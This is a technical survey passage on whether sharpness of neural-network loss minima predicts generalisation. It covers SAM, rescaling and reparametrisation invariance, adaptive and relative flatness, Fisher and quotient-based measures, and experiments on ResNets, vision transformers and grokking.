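If sharpness causes poor generalisation, reducing it during training should help. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a bound in which the test loss is at most the worst training loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². Their method, SAM, replaces that second term with ordinary weight decay and solves

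minimise over θ: (largest L(θ + ε) over all steps ε of length at most ρ) + λ‖θ‖²

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Finding the exact worst step would take too long, so SAM approximates it with two gradients per update:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ and take the uphill step ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at θ + ε, return to θ, and use that second gradient for the downhill step.

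The two-weight model shows how this favours flat minima. At a = 2 and b = 0.6, the gradient is (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, the uphill step leads to about (2.03, 0.70), where the gradient is (0.29, 0.84). Ordinary training subtracts a small multiple of the first gradient from the weights, which leaves a² − b² unchanged to first order, so with a small learning rate it ends at a minimum determined by its starting point. SAM instead subtracts a small multiple of the second gradient from the original weights, which reduces a² − b². SAM also reduces a² − b² on the other side of the valley, where ab is less than 1, so it drifts towards a = b = 1, the minimum with the lowest top eigenvalue.

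The gains in real networks were substantial. Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training up to twice as many epochs, because SAM computes two gradients per step. SAM still reduced the best test error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. For a heavily regularised network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%. When they randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 77.9% with SAM and 26.2% with ordinary training. Mixup, which trains on blends of images and does not target sharpness, reached 70.2%.

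SAM also reduced the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In a wide residual network without batch normalisation, this eigenvalue was about 1.0 at the end of training with SAM and 24 without it. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the fifth largest was at most 2.6 with SAM and up to 11.4 without it.

These results are good evidence that SAM improves generalisation, but weaker evidence that sharpness predicts it. SAM changes the whole course of training, so something else it does could cause both the lower sharpness and the better accuracy. Jiang and colleagues warn that it would also be inconclusive if penalising a measure failed to help, because the penalty may make optimisation harder or ordinary training may already keep the measure low.

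Two of Foret and colleagues' findings are hard to explain if SAM's benefit comes from lower sharpness on the full training set. First, SAM's second step holds ε fixed, although ε depends on θ. Including this dependence gives a more accurate gradient of the approximate objective, but it made performance worse in an initial experiment. Second, they varied m, the number of examples that share one uphill step, and smaller values tended to give better test accuracy. Their bound uses sharpness over the full training set, but sharpness measured with a smaller m predicted the generalisation gap better.

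When m is small, this quantity no longer mainly measures curvature. At a minimum of the full training loss, the gradient is zero and the worst step raises the loss by ½λ_max ρ². The gradients of individual examples usually do not vanish there, so with m = 1 the loss rises by about ρ times their average length. SAM may therefore work partly by shrinking these gradients. Jiang and colleagues found that, whichever of the seven settings they changed, networks whose gradients varied less at the end of training tended to generalise better, which is compatible with this explanation.

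## How sharpness changes with the parametrisation and the summary chosen

In the two-weight model f = abx, the Hessian's top eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Both settings give the same output for every input, so they do equally well on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses rescalings of this kind to argue that sharpness alone cannot explain generalisation.

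### Rescaling a ReLU network

Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by α and divide the next layer's by α without changing the function. The Hessian changes from H to

DHD

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each weight in the first layer and α for each weight in the second. Curvature within the first layer falls by a factor of α², and curvature within the second grows by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues prove that, at any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some choice of α makes the top eigenvalue as large as one likes. If network A generalises better than network B, a rescaled copy of A is therefore sharper than B and still generalises better.

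Rescaling can also raise many eigenvalues at once. If the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, at least r − n of the eigenvalues can be raised without limit. The 5,200-weight linear network in the section on symmetry has 640 non-zero eigenvalues at an exact fit and 200 weights in its smallest layer, so rescaling can raise at least 440 of them without limit.

However, rescaling between layers cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat. If the two layers contribute t₁ and t₂ to the trace, the rescaled trace is t₁/α² + α²t₂, which is at least 2√(t₁t₂). In the two-weight model this lower bound is 2, reached at a = b = 1. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (2019) therefore overstates the effect of rescaling when it states that rescaling can make such measures as small as possible as well as large.

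Measures based on finite steps have the same problem. In the two-weight model, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.0107 at a = b = 1. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, a step of the same length can double b or reduce it to zero, and the loss can rise by up to about 0.5. Dinh and colleagues apply this idea to ReLU networks in general by shrinking one layer until a permitted step can set all its weights to zero.

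Another definition of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers, so it cannot distinguish between these minima. In the two-weight model, the region is a strip along the hyperbola ab = 1. The strip's width in the b direction is proportional to 1/a, and the integral of 1/a diverges, so the strip has infinite area.

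They could not find a similar failure for the version of sharpness that Keskar and colleagues computed in a random subspace, as long as the network kept its usual parameters.

### What a change of parameters can and cannot alter

Rescaling is a special case of a smooth change of parameters, θ = φ(η), where η is the new list of parameters. If J is the matrix of first derivatives of φ, the Hessian with respect to η is

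JᵀHJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂θₖ) ∇²φₖ

At a minimum the gradient is zero, which leaves JᵀHJ. The choice of φ can reverse the ranking of two minima by sharpness. Suppose a loss with one parameter has equally curved minima at θ = 0 and θ = 1. Changing the parameter to η = θ(θ² + 0.01)^(−1/4), from a family that Dinh and colleagues suggest, divides the curvature at θ = 0 by 10 and roughly quadruples it at θ = 1.

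If φ is invertible with an invertible J, the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues stays the same at a minimum or saddle. For any direction v,

vᵀ(JᵀHJ)v = (Jv)ᵀH(Jv)

so the new curvature along v has the same sign as the old curvature along Jv. J maps a subspace on which the curvature is positive to another of the same dimension, and likewise for negative curvature, so neither count can change. This result is Sylvester's law of inertia. Every minimum of the two-weight model accordingly has one positive and one zero eigenvalue. At the saddle a = b = 0, measuring a in units ten times larger changes the eigenvalues from 1 and −1 to 10 and −10.

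Where the gradient is nonzero, changing the parametrisation can also change the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues, because the transformed Hessian includes a term that depends on the gradient. For example, the loss L = θ has no curvature, but substituting θ = η² gives it a second derivative of 2. The number of negative eigenvalues partway through training therefore depends on the parametrisation, although an invertible linear change such as layer rescaling preserves it everywhere.

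A change of parameters can alter the whole spectrum as much as any single summary of it. If all the eigenvalues are positive, we can measure distance along each eigenvector vᵢ in units of 1/√λᵢ, and every eigenvalue becomes 1. For the made-up spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 100 and 999,990 of 0.001, this removes the gap between outliers and bulk. Therefore, a measure that stays the same under every smooth change of parameters, and depends on more than the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues, must use something besides H, such as the size of the weights or the network's predictions.

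Some common techniques add parameters instead of exchanging them. Weight normalisation writes a weight vector as w = s·u/‖u‖, with a separate scale s. Multiplying u by c leaves the network's function unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to u by c². Dinh and colleagues show that this rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily flat, even when flatness is measured in a random subspace.

### Training restricts the choice

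Sharp copies of good networks exist, but training may never reach them. In *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Kamber and Parhi (2025) started gradient descent at a point within 10⁻¹² of a minimum, displaced from it along the steepest direction. When the top eigenvalue exceeded 2 divided by the learning rate, the weights moved away from that minimum and settled at a different one, unless the learning rate was very large.

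With a learning rate of 0.1 this limit is 20, which rules out a = 10 and b = 0.1 in the two-weight model. Gradient descent could still settle anywhere on the hyperbola with a between 0.22 and 4.47. These settings all compute the same function, but their top eigenvalues range from 2 to 20. Weight decay narrows the range further, because it favours a = b among equivalent settings. Sharpness could therefore be informative for trained networks even though it is not for arbitrary weights.

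PAC-Bayes theory suggests another reply, since its bound depends on both sharpness and the norm of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* argues that simple rescalings which lower one often raise the other. This trade-off is exact when multiplying all the weights by c leaves the function unchanged, because the rescaling multiplies ‖θ‖² by c² and divides the trace by c². It fails in the two-weight model, where ‖θ‖² and the trace both equal a² + b² at a minimum. Their product rises from 4 at a = b = 1 to about 10,000 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, a much larger change than in the trace alone.

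### Steps in proportion to the weights

Adaptive sharpness limits the relative change in each weight instead of the absolute change. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it, in its simplest form, as

the largest L(θ + δ) − L(θ) over all steps δ with Σᵢ (δᵢ/θᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

In the two-weight model, changing a and b by given fractions changes ab by the same amount at every point on the hyperbola. With ρ = 0.1, adaptive sharpness is therefore 0.0107 at every minimum. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of the weights that preserves the loss, and report that it tracks the generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness does.

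In practice they add a small constant to each |θᵢ| for stability, which makes the invariance approximate. With a constant of 0.01, the value for small steps is 8% higher at a = 10 and b = 0.1 than at a = b = 1. They describe the measure that Keskar and colleagues used as a special case of adaptive sharpness, but it adds 1 to each |θᵢ|, so it allows nearly equal absolute changes to all weights much smaller than 1. In the two-weight model, this measure is about nine times higher at the unbalanced minimum than at the balanced one.

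Gaining invariance to scale also means losing invariance to rotation. Take a linear network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with weights (1, 0) in both layers. Rotating the hidden units by 45 degrees makes both weight vectors (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the function unchanged. The top Hessian eigenvalue stays at 2, but adaptive sharpness halves for small steps. The non-zero weights are now 0.71 instead of 1, so the longest permitted step is only 0.71 times as long, and the rise in loss is proportional to the square of that length. Biases also need separate treatment, because scaling their steps by the size of the bias would make the measure depend on shifts in the biases, as Kwon and colleagues show. Their generalisation bound still contains ordinary ‖θ‖², so rescaling a network changes the guarantee even though its adaptive sharpness stays the same.

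### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, also combine curvature with the size of the weights, but for one layer at a time. If the layer's weight matrix W has rows w₁, w₂, and so on, relative flatness is

κ = Σₛₜ (wₛ · wₜ) tr(Hₛₜ)

where Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian for rows s and t. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. Multiplying the layer by α and dividing another by α multiplies each dot product by α² and divides each block by α², so κ stays the same. For the output weight of the two-weight model, κ = b²a² = 1 at every minimum.

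If h is the vector of features entering the layer, changing W to W + WA has the same effect on the output as changing h to h + Ah. At a minimum of the loss, with m features, random relative changes of size δ raise the loss by about δ²κ/(2m) on average. κ therefore describes how well the network performs on examples whose features are close to those of a training example.

Relative flatness is useful for predicting performance on new data only if nearby features have the same label and the training examples are representative, as Petzka and colleagues state. On synthetic data, they found that the correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap disappeared when labels varied within small neighbourhoods. Their general bound improves very slowly with more data, in proportion to N^(−2/(4+m)), where N is the number of training examples and m is the number of features. For 512 features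 and 50,000 examples this factor is 0.96, so the bound is almost as weak as with a single example. They expect typical data to behave much better than this worst case.

Relative flatness, κ, can still change if we rescale the incoming features separately. With squared error, one output, weights (1, 1) and features (1, 1), κ is 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 raises κ to 102.01. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each feature by its spread over the data. Their theorem uses the variance as the divisor, but only the standard deviation cancels the rescaling.

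### A proxy that differs between identical classifiers

Even an invariant measure can lose its invariance when researchers replace it with something easier to compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines an upper bound on the relative flatness of a classifier's last layer. For one example with predicted probabilities p, the exact value and the proxy are

exact: ‖h‖² tr(WᵀAW), where A = diag(p) − ppᵀ

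proxy: ‖h‖² ‖W‖² (1 − ‖p‖²), where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm

Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts every logit equally, so the predictions stay the same. The exact value also stays the same, but the proxy can grow without limit. Setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention, doubles the proxy on average compared with weights whose rows average to zero. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 without an artificial shift, the excess started at only 10% to 12%, and weight decay then shrank it.

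The consequences are greater when the proxy is used as a training penalty, because classifiers with identical predictions can then receive different updates. Opazo made 45 pairs of classifiers with the same predictions and shifted one classifier in each pair until its proxy was 100 times larger. After a single matched training step, the predictions differed in every pair. In five full ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was between 0.99 and 1.00. Subtracting the mean row from W before computing the penalty kept the image classifiers' predictions within 10⁻¹³ of each other. The hundredfold shifts were deliberately extreme, so these tests prove that the penalty depends on the parametrisation but not that it affects ordinary training this much.

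Han and colleagues used this penalty in 2025 to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo's result makes such experiments hard to interpret, because the penalty acts partly on something that does not affect the classifier. His own long runs did not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. Centring also does not make the proxy accurate. On small transformers trained to do modular addition, the centred proxy was still more than 100 times the exact value.

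A robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues derived from the proxy in 2026 has a separate error. The guarantee assumes that each example's gradient is zero at a minimum of the training loss, but only the average gradient has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, x = 1, two of class 1 and one of class 0, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Changing x to 0.99 raises the loss of a class-1 example by 0.0023, over 210 times the maximum the guarantee allows. Unlike the dependence on parametrisation, this error would remain if everyone used centred weights.

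### Measuring change in the function instead

The Fisher-geometric sharpness tr(F⁻¹H) of Ahmed and colleagues uses the network's predictions to set the scale. Under any smooth invertible change of parameters, including rotations, F and H become JᵀFJ and JᵀHJ, so F⁻¹H becomes J⁻¹(F⁻¹H)J, which has the same trace. The measure requires F to have an inverse, which it lacks when the network has a continuous symmetry, because F, like G, is zero along that symmetry. Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a metric based on a ReLU network's behaviour is singular for this reason.

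With its added constant, the diagonal estimate that Ahmed and colleagues use does have an inverse. Layer rescaling multiplies the matching diagonal entries of F and H by the same factor, so apart from sampling error, only the added constant can change their ratio. Ahmed and colleagues warn that the estimate is only approximately invariant, but they attribute its changes under layer rescaling to the diagonal approximation.

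This constant may have dominated their results. When they varied the batch size, the trace of the ordinary Hessian ranged from 0.8 to 1,659, but the estimated Fisher sharpness was always about 430 to 500 times the trace. The new measure was therefore little more than a rescaled trace in these experiments. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the two are proportional because F is nearly the same in all directions. That is unlikely, because F equals G in a softmax classifier and G is strongly anisotropic in trained networks. Their printed generalisation bound also has the sharpness in the denominator, so it improves as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what they conclude from it.

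Another approach treats all equivalent parameter settings as one point in a smaller space, called a quotient. For the two-weight model, each point of the quotient is a value of c = ab, and the loss is ½(c − 1)². The curvature at the minimum is 1, so there is no longer a zero eigenvalue. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that part of the degeneracy in networks with one hidden layer also comes from the representation and not from the function.

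In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) uses the trace of the Hessian on this quotient, for squared error and networks that fit every example exactly. He proves that this trace is at most 2B divided by the learning rate, where B is the batch size, if one step of stochastic gradient descent does not, on average, increase the squared length of any small deviation from the minimum. In a small ReLU network, all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size satisfied the bound.

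The quotient removes the symmetry but does not determine how to measure distance between different functions. If the target in the two-weight model were 3 instead of 1, the curvature at the minimum would be 1 in c but 9 in log c. Miyagawa's definition takes the metric as given, so two researchers using different metrics could compute different values for the same network.

Transformers need a quotient that removes more symmetries, because their attention layers compute scores from dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix, and the keys by its inverse transpose, leaves all the scores unchanged. Rescaling single weights covers only a small part of these changes. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, therefore define geodesic sharpness as the worst loss within a given distance on the quotient. They measure this distance along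 geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines in a curved space.

Computing these paths exactly is impractical. Approximating them to first order gives existing forms of adaptive sharpness, but Da Silva and colleagues report needing higher-order terms to recover a correlation with generalisation in transformers. Geodesic sharpness is invariant only to the symmetries that its quotient includes, and the approximation makes even that invariance inexact. The quotient may also not be smooth at exceptional weights, since *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) establishes smoothness only at generic weights for transformers with GELU activations.

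### Trace and top eigenvalue can rank minima differently

Even with the parametrisation fixed, the choice of summary affects which minima count as flat. Kamber and Parhi study networks that multiply several weight matrices together to reproduce a target matrix M. With two factors, M = UVᵀ, and loss ‖M − UVᵀ‖², they prove that the top eigenvalue at any minimum is

λ_max = 2(σ_max(U)² + σ_max(V)²)

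where σ_max is a matrix's largest singular value. The other singular values don't appear in the formula, so they can vary without affecting the top eigenvalue as long as they stay below the largest. The trace, by contrast, depends on all of them. Kamber and Parhi compare the top eigenvalue with a scaled trace, 2(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) in Frobenius norms, which for square matrices is proportional to the ordinary trace.

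Their example has a 3 × 3 target with 11, 2 and 1 on the diagonal. A balanced minimum splits each entry equally between the two factors, so both have √11, √2 and 1 on the diagonal. Kamber and Parhi instead split the 2 into ⅔ and 3. The third minimum in the table is the balanced one with U multiplied by √1.2 and V divided by √1.2.

| Minimum | Top eigenvalue | Scaled trace |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 56 |
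| Middle entry split into ⅔ and 3 | 44 | 66.9 |
| Balanced, then rescaled | 44.7 | 56.9 |

The first two minima tie for the lowest possible top eigenvalue, but only the first has the lowest trace. The second minimum has a lower top eigenvalue than the third but a higher trace. Kamber and Parhi use the tie to correct an earlier claim by Ghosh and colleagues that the flattest minima must be balanced. The claim is true when flatness is measured by the scaled trace, but not when it is measured by the top eigenvalue.

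For a target matrix that is not square, no minimum is flattest by both the ordinary trace and the top eigenvalue. With 10 rows and 20 columns, the ordinary trace is 2(10‖V‖² + 20‖U‖²), which favours a smaller U. At the minima with the lowest trace, the top eigenvalue is about 6% above its lowest value. All the minima of a given target reproduce the same matrix and therefore make the same predictions, so neither ranking can predict which would do better on new data.

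## Does sharpness predict generalisation?

The claim that flat minima generalise better can mean that flatter networks tend to have a smaller generalisation gap (a correlation), that making a network flatter improves its performance on new data (a causal claim), or that every sufficiently flat minimum generalises well (a guarantee). Evidence for one need not support the others. A training method can lower sharpness and improve accuracy through separate mechanisms, so observing both does not show that the lower sharpness caused the improvement. A single flat network that generalises badly disproves the guarantee, but the correlation can still hold.

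### Averages can hide failures

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by its average success. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averages can hide failures, and proposed judging a measure by its worst settings instead. All 24 measures they examined failed in their worst settings. A measure that ranks every pair of networks correctly in nine settings and wrongly in a tenth has an average τ of 0.8, even though its rankings would mislead anyone working in the tenth. The best sharpness measure in the study by Jiang and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, because it ranked networks that differ in depth far more accurately than networks that differ in dropout.

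### Confident networks look flat

*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) provided an early counterexample, using the top Hessian eigenvalue of DenseNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. In ordinary training, larger batches raised this eigenvalue, as Keskar and colleagues would have predicted. But regularised networks generalised better than unregularised ones, even though their top eigenvalues tended to be larger.

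Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, gave a reason to expect this. With cross-entropy loss, a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its outputs. Suppose a two-class network assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class. Doubling its output weights changes none of its predicted classes but raises this probability to 0.9999. The factor ℓ″ = p(1 − p) in the Gauss–Newton term G then falls from 0.0099 to 0.0001, so the curvature of G along the output weights falls about 97-fold. Weight decay keeps weights small, so Granziol predicted that it would make networks sharper while helping them generalise.

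His experiments supported this. In logistic regression on MNIST digits, the strongest weight decay raised the top eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8 and validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1%. In a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.4% and made the Frobenius norm of the Hessian 60 times larger. In a wide residual network, it raised accuracy by more than 5 points and made the top eigenvalue almost 30 times larger. Changing the optimiser had a similar effect. A VGG-16 trained with Gadam, which combines Adam with weight decay and averages the weights over training, generalised better than one trained with SGD, but its top eigenvalue was almost 40 times larger.

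The extra sharpness of the larger networks probably reflects both the scale of their weights and the confidence of their predictions. Batch normalisation makes a layer's output independent of the scale of its incoming weights, so halving those weights quadruples the curvature with respect to them without changing the function. Some of the extra sharpness could therefore come from a difference in weight scale, and adaptive sharpness would remove that part. Higher confidence changes the predicted probabilities, so no correction for layer rescaling removes its effect.

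This may also explain why Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result for weight decay. They stopped every network at about the same cross-entropy and measured sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Granziol trained for a fixed number of epochs, so his unregularised networks could become more confident and therefore flatter.

### Transformers, fine-tuning and unfamiliar data

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger and newer models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples. Their main measure was the largest increase in loss from changing each weight by at most a small fraction of its size, averaged over groups of 256 examples. To remove the effect of confidence, they also computed a version that first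 divides each example's logits by their standard deviation across classes. In the correlations below, a positive τ means that sharper networks tend to have higher test error.

Across 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. When the logits were normalised, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or a related technique from the rest, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error.

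The next test compared 71 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest error on ImageNet. On sketches, artistic renderings and deliberately difficult photographs, the flatter versions did consistently worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A high learning rate leads to flatter solutions, but it also moves the model further from CLIP's original features, which work better on unfamiliar images.

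Finally, they examined 50 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed. On one set of unusual sentences, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation with sharpness did not exceed 0.04 on any test set.

These large models may not have been close to a minimum, in which case worst-case sharpness mainly measures the gradient instead of the curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with the other. For the transformers it was −0.68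 without logit normalisation, so the sharper model had the lower test error in about 84% of pairs. The overall conclusion was the same for all 12 definitions of sharpness they tried.

Diagonal linear networks show why there may be no definition of sharpness that predicts generalisation on every dataset. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ of two parameters. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Compared with β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the solution β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter by the average measure (1 against 2) but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against 0.5). The average measure ranks the better kind of solution as flatter when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure does so when all of them matter, so the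 right choice of measure depends on the data.

The derivation is flawed because it assumes whitened inputs, for which only one β fits the data. Without whitening, the average formula still holds if each input has the same mean square, but the worst-case formula becomes approximate. Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 such networks on a task where 90% of the true weights were zero. The rescaled trace reached a τ of about 0.8 with test loss, and the ordinary trace did worse. The rescaled trace and the rescaled top eigenvalue could rank the networks in opposite orders.

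### Sharpness within one training recipe

Defenders of sharpness can reply that it shouldn't be expected to compare networks trained in different ways. The results for ResNets with matching augmentation support this reply. So do those in *Rényi Sharpness*, where Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay within single architectures and found a strong correlation between generalisation and a measure of how uneven the spectrum is. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives a close upper bound on the top eigenvalue and reports that it is associated with test performance. The bound is small for about 90% of the solutions examined and large for the rest, which have distorted decision boundaries.

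This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim much narrower. The narrower claim still fails for the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where Andriushchenko and colleagues found no strong positive correlation even within groups trained alike. Where it holds, sharpness may add little information beyond the training settings. In both architectures, a higher learning rate went with lower sharpness, especially within those groups. Batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay affect the noise in SGD in much the same way as the learning rate. Many earlier studies varied exactly these settings, so the correlations they found may largely reflect one underlying cause. The correlation is real in some families of networks, but there is no way to know its sign in a new family in advance.

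### Lowering the top eigenvalue on purpose

Changing sharpness deliberately tests more directly whether it affects generalisation. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) did this in several ways in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, mostly with VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy, using batches of 100 or 5,000 images in the main comparison. They tested dropout with a small fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing.

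| Change in training | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, large batches | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised in proportion, small batches | Falls | About the same |
| SAM with a larger radius, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| SAM with a larger radius, large batches | Falls | Falls slightly |
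| Very high dropout | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added, high learning rate | About the same | Rises |

Some networks trained with small and large batches ended with similar top eigenvalues, but the small-batch networks were much more accurate. This rules out the idea that flatness improves generalisation only once the top eigenvalue is low enough.

The results for SAM depend on the architecture. A residual network without batch normalisation behaved like the VGG11 in the table. But in a VGG11 with batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy with both small and large batches. Kaur and colleagues ran that experiment with only one random seed.

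These experiments show that lowering the top eigenvalue is not enough to improve generalisation, but they do not rule out a benefit, because each intervention also changes other things. Very high dropout, for example, could make a network flatter while preventing it from learning useful features. The networks had equal training accuracy but not necessarily equal loss, so differences in confidence could still have affected their curvature. Kaur and colleagues note that their conclusions may not hold for other sharpness measures, such as the trace.

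### Networks that are sharper and better

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares regularised networks with unregularised ones that started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order. Two of its measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, are unaffected by layer rescaling. Higher values of relative flatness mean sharper minima. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow by the same proportion. The table gives the paper's averages over ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with each method. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalisation gap.

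| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100.0% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100.0% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100.0% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 | 5.57 |

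The baseline is the flattest and least accurate network. The network trained with augmentation and SAM is the sharpest and most accurate, and it also does best on corrupted images (71.4% against 58.6% for the baseline). Its confidence is also closer to its accuracy, with an average gap of 0.014 compared with the baseline's 0.186.

Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this to the function the network has learned. If two classes lie close together, a good classifier needs a tight boundary between them, and small changes in its weights can leave examples on the wrong side. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. Training on random labels produced much sharper minima still, with irregular boundaries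 and poor test accuracy. A sharp minimum can therefore result from either memorisation or a correct solution to a hard problem.

Differences in confidence are another possible explanation, which the paper's comparisons do not rule out. Relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm both shrink as a network assigns higher probability to its training labels, even if its predicted classes stay the same. In the table, the two sharpest groups are the only ones that fit the training set imperfectly. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, augmentation barely changed test accuracy (50.3% to 50.8%), but training accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.8% and the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.48 to 25.9. The circles have the same problem, because closer circles probably take longer to separate and all these networks trained for 300 epochs. Comparing networks at equal training loss would help distinguish the two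 explanations.

The paper also found that the correlation depends on how the networks were trained. Flatter networks had clearly smaller generalisation gaps among those trained without regularisation, but there was no such pattern among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Pooling groups could even produce a trend opposite to the one within them, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

### Making networks sharper on purpose

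Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* that generalisation requires flatness. They first studied grokking, or delayed generalisation, in a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic. A measure of neural collapse began to improve during memorisation. Relative flatness, a measure that is lower for flatter minima, stayed high and fell sharply only around the time generalisation began.

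They then tested both properties by intervention. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a penalty that discouraged neural collapse left test accuracy unchanged, so collapse is not necessary for good performance. To discourage flatness, they rewarded high values of relative flatness. When they kept this reward throughout training, accuracy was about 60% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 78% without it, and 38% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 43%. When they removed the reward partway through, accuracy recovered, and relative flatness on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. They report similar behaviour in two small language models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

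This is the best experimental evidence that sharpness can harm generalisation, because the researchers deliberately changed it and then undid the change. But it does not show that flatness is necessary for generalisation. A network that gets 60% on ten classes, where guessing would get 10%, has generalised substantially despite its high relative flatness (higher values mean a sharper minimum). The most accurate networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues had an even higher value, 4,971, although the two papers compute the quantity differently.

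The intervention also changes more than flatness. Han and colleagues rewarded high values of the proxy that Opazo criticised, which is higher when the network's predictions are uncertain, so the reward conflicts directly with the cross-entropy loss, as they acknowledge. After removing the reward, they applied standard regularisation, which could account for part of the recovery.

Their theorem linking neural collapse to flatness illustrates the role of confidence. For a collapsed network with k classes, whose class means lie at distance M from their centre, relative flatness is at most about

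s²k³M⁴ exp(−sM²k/(k − 1))

where s is the scale of the output weights. With ten classes and M = 1, doubling s from 10 to 20 lowers this limit about 17,000-fold. If the output biases double too, the predicted classes stay the same. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) makes a similar objection to the proxy and concludes that its changes during grokking do not by themselves show that flatness selects the solution that generalises.

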